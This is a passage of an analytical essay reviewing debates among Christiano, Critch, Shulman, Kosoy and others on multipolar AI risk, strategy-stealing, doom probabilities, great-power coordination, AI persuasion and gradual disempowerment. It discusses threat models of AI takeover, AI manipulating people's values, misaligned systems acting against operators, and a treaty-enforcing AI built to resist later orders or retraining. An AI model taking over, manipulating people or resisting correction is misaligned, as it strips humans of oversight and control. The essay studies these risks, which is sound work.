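Christiano put the present global savings rate at about 25 per cent, so the last row is plausible. But people don't have to spend a constant fraction of a growing income. Suppose you spend three quarters of your income today and never increase that amount, while your rivals save everything. Your spending soon becomes a tiny part of your income, and your share settles at about a quarter of what it was, however long growth continues. Critch agreed that the cost of supporting humans is tiny in the long run, but he expected the danger early, which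 is when most of this loss occurs.

The calculation also assumes that property is secure and that AI obeys its owner. A person whose share has fallen to 1 per cent is still about a hundred times richer than before, but this doesn't help if the owners of the other 99 per cent can take that wealth by force. Christiano noted that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this example involves, and that people lose wealth much faster through war than through saving little. He therefore thought the most likely harms from such competition were a space race with insecure property rights or a war between blocs with different savings rates, and that people should think about treaties to prevent them.

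The example also leaves out that rivals may earn more on what they invest, which matters to Critch's board. If regular meetings slowed a company's growth rate by a tenth, it would keep only about 40 per cent of its share over the same 10,000-fold expansion. If they slowed it by a hundredth, it would keep about 91 per cent. The dispute therefore depends on the size of the overhead, which neither Christiano nor Critch measured. Christiano believed it was extremely low unless alignment itself proved difficult, while Critch believed that coordination would make it high by default.

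### The rival that everyone copies

When pressed on where the advantage would come from, Critch described two competing cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares more about efficiency and power develops within A. It makes A more productive, but the shift is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. (Carl Shulman, however, expected governments with honest AI advisers to step in.) By the time A threatens B, A's leaders can no longer restrain the subculture, and B encourages a similar subculture in order to keep up.

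This version fits the question better than the production web does, because the subculture's AI is aligned with its users, who don't mind what happens to humanity.

Christiano asked why such people would win. Those who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence later, and a small share of their starting resources would pay for rapidly rising living standards. He could see an advantage if the subculture was willing to use misaligned AI, but Critch had ruled that out. He also mentioned Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with shared values may coordinate better. For instance, researchers who share their users' aims can give their findings away, while others restrict access to bargain over the price.

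Critch thought something like this was central to his story. When people in culture B want more influence, the easiest way is often to copy or invest in the power-maximising parts of culture A. Those parts then multiply in both cultures, cooperate because they share a goal, and eventually overwhelm the cultures they belong to.

Christiano tested this on an imaginary case in which the United States and China both make widgets. On Critch's account, the two widget industries should cooperate better than the two countries do. But an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms would lose out to one that sold them, and selling them would also benefit the United States. Competition therefore favours firms that bargain hard with their foreign counterparts.

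Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. They might, but aligned firms could make the same deal, so it gives power-maximisers no advantage. He added that competition favours the parts of a company that bargain quickly and have simple aims, and that these are likely to care less about people. That is plausible, since two firms can agree on a price more easily than on what makes a good life. But he gave no example of a deal that only firms with simple aims could make, and without one it is unclear why those parts of a company would win.

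### Copying what works

Christiano's replies rely on an idea he had set out two years earlier in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

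The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in these games, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and both would win, which is impossible. The looser argument for AI is that if people begin with 99 per cent of the world's resources and can copy whatever the unaligned AIs do with the other 1 per cent, they should expect to end up with about 99 per cent. Christiano told Dai that he meant this as a premise to use in other arguments, and he listed many ways it could be false.

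The most important problem is that people may not know how to align AI. If the only machines capable of superhuman thinking have other goals, people can't copy a strategy that depends on such thinking. An unaligned AI could also threaten to kill people, who are more fragile than it is and can't make an equivalent threat. And people care about the present, so they may use resources now that an AI would save. Christiano thought this would give unaligned AI a one-time advantage, but Dai replied that even that could lose humanity much of the universe's potential value. In the same exchange, Christiano said people might also hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

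Dai's more basic objection was that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and one common mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that the user need not understand the strategy, because the instruction could be something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which leaves the method to the AI. Dai suspected him of using a narrow sense of "preferences" to argue that such an AI is safe and a broad one to argue that it can compete. Christiano replied that by preferences he meant what people would want on reflection, including their wish to stay in control.

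Critch's fear and Christiano's remedy both begin with people copying whatever gains power fastest. Christiano considers this harmless as long as the copied strategy still serves its owners when they want to use the power it gained, so his argument depends more on alignment than Critch's does.

Rohin Shah compared the production web with Christiano's story of the failing sensors in his Alignment Newsletter. He thought both reasonably described the same plausible scenario, which Critch presents mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano as a failure of intent alignment. In his view, removing either failure, or making it much less severe, would make the stories implausible. He guessed that an additional technical researcher would do somewhat more good by working on alignment, but thought the researcher's own interest in one problem or the other mattered more.

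## Could aligned AI help people coordinate, and what would remain unsolved?

In the comments on the story of the failing sensors, Critch told Christiano he suspected that researchers expected too much from alignment. Christiano replied that he did not hold the view Critch was criticising. He thought AI progress would create or worsen many existential risks (threats of extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential) besides failures of intent alignment. But he did think intent alignment was enough to prevent the production web. He hoped aligned AI might help people with the other problems, as he had told Wei Dai in 2019. He didn't assume it would be good at everything, and he agreed with Critch that an aligned system does not automatically bargain well.

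### How much risk would remain

In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast, AXRP, Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. That figure allows for the chance that people succeed. If they failed as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100 per cent. He considered misalignment one of the worst threats, but a minority of the ways humanity might fall short of its potential.

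Christiano described two other kinds of risk. The first comes from acceleration. If changes that used to take centuries take a couple of years, a destructive war that might have been generations away could happen very soon. People might blame AI for it, much as they could blame the industrial revolution for nuclear war. Christiano thought a later civilisation, largely run by AI, would mostly have to deal with such risks. The second kind arises early, before AI is competent enough to help much, so humans have to do most of the work. He was most scared that AI would change how people talk and think about what they want. They might end up content with values they would once have rejected, with nobody outside the process to point out the mistake.

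Christiano gave more detailed numbers in his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* turns into diagrams. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 per cent. "Powerful" here means able to make human labour obsolete. The total breaks down as follows:

| How humanity ruins its future | Chance |
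|---|---|
| AI built by humans takes over | 15% |
| That AI doesn't take over, but smarter AI that it builds does | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| Something else, such as a permanent dystopia, mass insanity or unwise commitments | 15% |

Takeover accounts for slightly less than half of the total. If there were no takeover, the chance of ruin would be 24 in 78, or about 31 per cent. The chance in a world with aligned AI could be different, because the 31 per cent includes worlds where people avoid a takeover by other means, and because aligned AI might also reduce the other risks. Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent the next. Only the 15 per cent for takeover by AI that humans built had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring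 even to that.

The last row drew the most disagreement. One commenter thought the world was very robust and that people would have to actively try to derail it. Another objected to sorting futures into good and irreversibly ruined, because some could be terrible without being permanent. For example, an immortal dictator might rule for a thousand years and then give way to something much better. A third wondered whether the risk might be a good one to work on because it is so neglected. The reply was that people today probably can't influence it much, since it arises when humanity already has a huge amount of superhuman AI labour to call on. How worrying the last two rows are therefore depends a good deal on what that labour could do.

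### Would the great powers make a deal?

Carl Shulman made the most detailed case for hope in his replies to Critch. He supposed that alignment works well enough that a government's own AI won't blatantly lie to it about humanity's impending extermination. Superintelligent advisers would then tell leaders that war or unregulated AI havens would lead to their own deaths and everyone else's.

Only a few governments would have to agree. When Shulman wrote in 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world economy of over $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers could force a slowdown on companies and smaller countries, and could absorb large losses while staying ahead of everyone else. Because their own survival would be at stake, Shulman expected them to respond as they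 have to the threat of nuclear war, which they have so far avoided. He thought climate policy was a poor comparison because its benefits are distant and widely shared. Aligned AI advisers would also help each government detect and suppress an AI company that tried to overthrow it. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

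The argument requires fairly little of alignment but a good deal of leaders. They have to believe the warning, which is difficult if a misaligned adviser would sound just as sincere, and act on a trend that may look harmless for years. In Critch's story of the two cultures, the dangerous shift is too subtle to prompt a meeting. A capable adviser ought to notice a slow trend and project it forward, so subtlety alone doesn't defeat Shulman's argument, but a forecast of distant trouble is easier to ignore than an imminent threat.

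Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that the United States and China would not race to the bottom in giving up control of their AI. His own estimate of at least 10 per cent for extinction through such a race had fallen significantly over about three years, as computer scientists became more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments put pressure on the industry. Shulman gave no number. He thought that even with aligned advisers, the two countries might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but probably wouldn't. He expected reasonably good one-to-one alignment to remove most of the danger, because he thought competition was mainly dangerous when it led people to give misaligned AI too much freedom.

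These positions are closer than they sound. Critch's 10 per cent covers races both with and without misaligned AI, so we can't tell from it how much risk he thought would remain after alignment was solved.

Another commenter described how a catastrophic war could happen even if AI systems were aligned and leaders weren't reckless. Two governments hand most military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe are very good at making them. The systems are trying to help, but they are bad at bargaining. They commit to retaliating at the slightest provocation, and they persuade their governments, in good faith, that this is the best strategy and won't end in catastrophe. Something then triggers these commitments and war begins. Either it moves too fast for people to intervene, or they decide that their best chance is to keep trusting the AI systems. The systems fight on until humanity is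 extinct or civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery.

Shulman found it implausible that governments would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should not be awful at forecasting the risk of using them. Bargaining could still fail, but leaders should have had fair warning of the odds. The commenter was less sure, because leaders might see their AI do well at many other tasks and assume it was good at this one too, especially if they were in a hurry to deploy it. Governments have also trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, that might be because researchers had already spent years testing how AIs handle conflict.

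The example shows that aligned AI could cause a catastrophe through incompetence, which Christiano's definition always allowed. It is less clear that an AI so bad at forecasting would be good enough at everything else to win that much trust. Even accurate forecasting wouldn't remove the danger entirely. Two governments could each know that a threat carries a 5 per cent chance of war, decide that the gain is worth the risk, and keep making threats until one leads to war. At 5 per cent each, the chance of war passes one half after 14 threats.

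### Could AI design the agreement?

Vanessa Kosoy understood Critch to be arguing that bargaining research matters because rivals under pressure will cut back on keeping AI aligned unless their AIs can agree that none of them will. AIs that can make such deals also benefit their owners, so companies would want them once someone knew how to build them.

Kosoy objected that people with aligned AI could ask it to design cooperative AI, even if it was bad at cooperating itself. Kosoy also argued that uncooperative AIs would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. Kosoy wanted more research on both points, but thought that solving one-to-one alignment might plausibly solve cooperation too. Similarly, another commenter asked why, if many of Critch's automated chief executives can foresee the disaster, one of them doesn't propose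 a scheme to its board and start negotiating with the other companies.

The second half of Kosoy's argument needs the extra assumption that rival AIs can inspect one another or make promises they can't break. An AI loses little by changing itself to cooperate only with those it can recognise as cooperative, but one that cooperates with everybody can be exploited. Critch thought technical inventions could help, such as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. These can transfer digital money when a condition is met, but they can't by themselves check what is happening inside a foreign data centre. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the American and Chinese AIs jointly design a new AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty, even against later orders or retraining. Each country would have to be sure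 that the other's AI had hidden nothing in the design.

Christiano thought that coordination among reasonably aligned AIs would be much like coordination among people, so he expected more from improving existing institutions than from training groups of AIs to cooperate. He also thought that better cooperation has a drawback, because it speeds up human activity and so brings many future problems closer. He considered this a better tradeoff than giving people bigger brains, but a worse one than giving people and institutions more accurate beliefs. Critch agreed with that ranking but added that some beliefs are self-fulfilling, such as the belief that rivals will cheat, which gives people a reason to cheat first.

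People would also need to have aligned AI in time for it to help them reach an agreement. Kosoy suspected that aligned systems would need a significant head start to compete with unaligned ones. Shulman thought the more important coordination problems come earlier, between the humans developing the technology, before they have a trusted superintelligence to advise them.

Events in 2026 support Shulman on this point. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, and critics cited that decision in a November public statement calling the company unsafe (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). A promise to stop alone is hard to keep if rivals carry on. Joint promises are easier, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are now carrying out a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September. *Trump's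 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that they have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could make a later agreement easier to check, but hiring one does not commit a company to slow down, and none of the six companies is Chinese.

### Arguments that nobody can check

Even a perfect treaty would leave some risks, including AI-powered persuasion, which Dai and Christiano argued about at length under the story of the failing sensors. Christiano imagined automated systems reading most messages before he did and telling him what effect the sender intended. He thought recognising a manipulative message took about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker generates many messages and sends the one most likely to mislead, an equally capable defender can predict the same effect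 and explain the error.

Dai had in mind a subtler attack, in which an AI could imitate an ordinary conversation about ethics and gradually steer someone towards a chosen conclusion. The victim's own AI might not find the flaw in the argument unless someone had already worked out which kinds of reasoning lead to the truth about ethics. A filter could flag any unexpected change of mind as a sign of manipulation, but that would also discourage honest ones, and moral progress would then depend on what the filters let through.

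Christiano answered that the defender would notice, after a few messages, that the errors all pushed in the same direction. He acknowledged that the defender might be unable to tell manipulation from a good argument when the answer depends on things that only other people know, because it sees only the message the attacker picked and none of those the attacker rejected. Otherwise he wanted to postpone the problem, with people getting safely through the period of rapid change first and taking up the deepest moral questions afterwards, relying on carefully chosen sources. He thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, although it didn't seem especially hard in principle. Postponement works only if nobody makes irreversible decisions in the meantime, and unwise commitments are among the failures that make up the last 15 per cent in his table.

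### What happens when institutions no longer need people?

Shulman's argument relies on governments that want to protect their citizens, or at least themselves. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Culture depends on people to create it and pass it on. This dependence helps keep institutions roughly in line with human interests, alongside explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less, and the explicit controls weaken too.

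The effects also spread from one part of society to another. Companies that earn their money through AI can use that money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws and opinions then favour more automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence over society this way without any AI staging a coup, and that this could end in extinction or something comparably bad. They argue that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. For example, a tax office's AI can do what the office wants while the state as a whole comes to depend less on the people it taxes.

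*Gradual Disempowerment* resembles Part I of Christiano's essay. Both describe a slow loss of control that people can reasonably dispute while it is happening, and in both, AI pursues the bad goals of existing institutions more effectively than people did. But the AI systems in Christiano's version act against what their operators want, while those in *Gradual Disempowerment* may be aligned. The problem there is who operates them and what those operators still need from everyone else.

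In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that such a failure was plausible if people could align individual AIs with their designers' intentions at little extra cost, and he cited Kosoy's and Christiano's replies to Critch. He was more worried that some humans would use AI to gain far more power than others. Christiano had drawn a similar distinction in 2021. When Critch said that many people already feel used by their employers, Christiano answered that this showed the economy serving some people better than others, not companies failing their own shareholders.

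The distinction matters because somebody still owns the machines. If AI is aligned with its owners, they keep their influence unless competition takes it away, and the savings calculation suggests that competition alone does this slowly as long as property is secure. So *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a stronger case that most people could lose their influence than that all of humanity could. Alignment with owners is still little comfort to people with no capital, because the AI running the economy would serve someone else.

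In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) develop this version of the worry by comparing AI to oil. States that live on oil revenue often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes, and AI could similarly free governments and companies from depending on people's labour. Norway, the usual counterexample, had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the sudden version. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, any of whom might refuse, but a leader with loyal AI soldiers and officials would need far fewer. Aligning AI with its operator makes this danger worse, unless developers also build AI that refuses to help with a coup.

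In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complained that optimists keep changing which part of society they rely on to protect people. If the economy stops needing people, they expect the state to redistribute the proceeds, and when asked why the state would keep doing so, they point to some other part of society. He was also wary of leaving the whole problem to future AI. Aligned AI advisers could explain to voters what they stand to lose and perhaps suggest laws to protect them. This advice would be most useful while governments still depend on those voters for taxes, labour and soldiers, because afterwards the voters might understand their position but be unable to change it.
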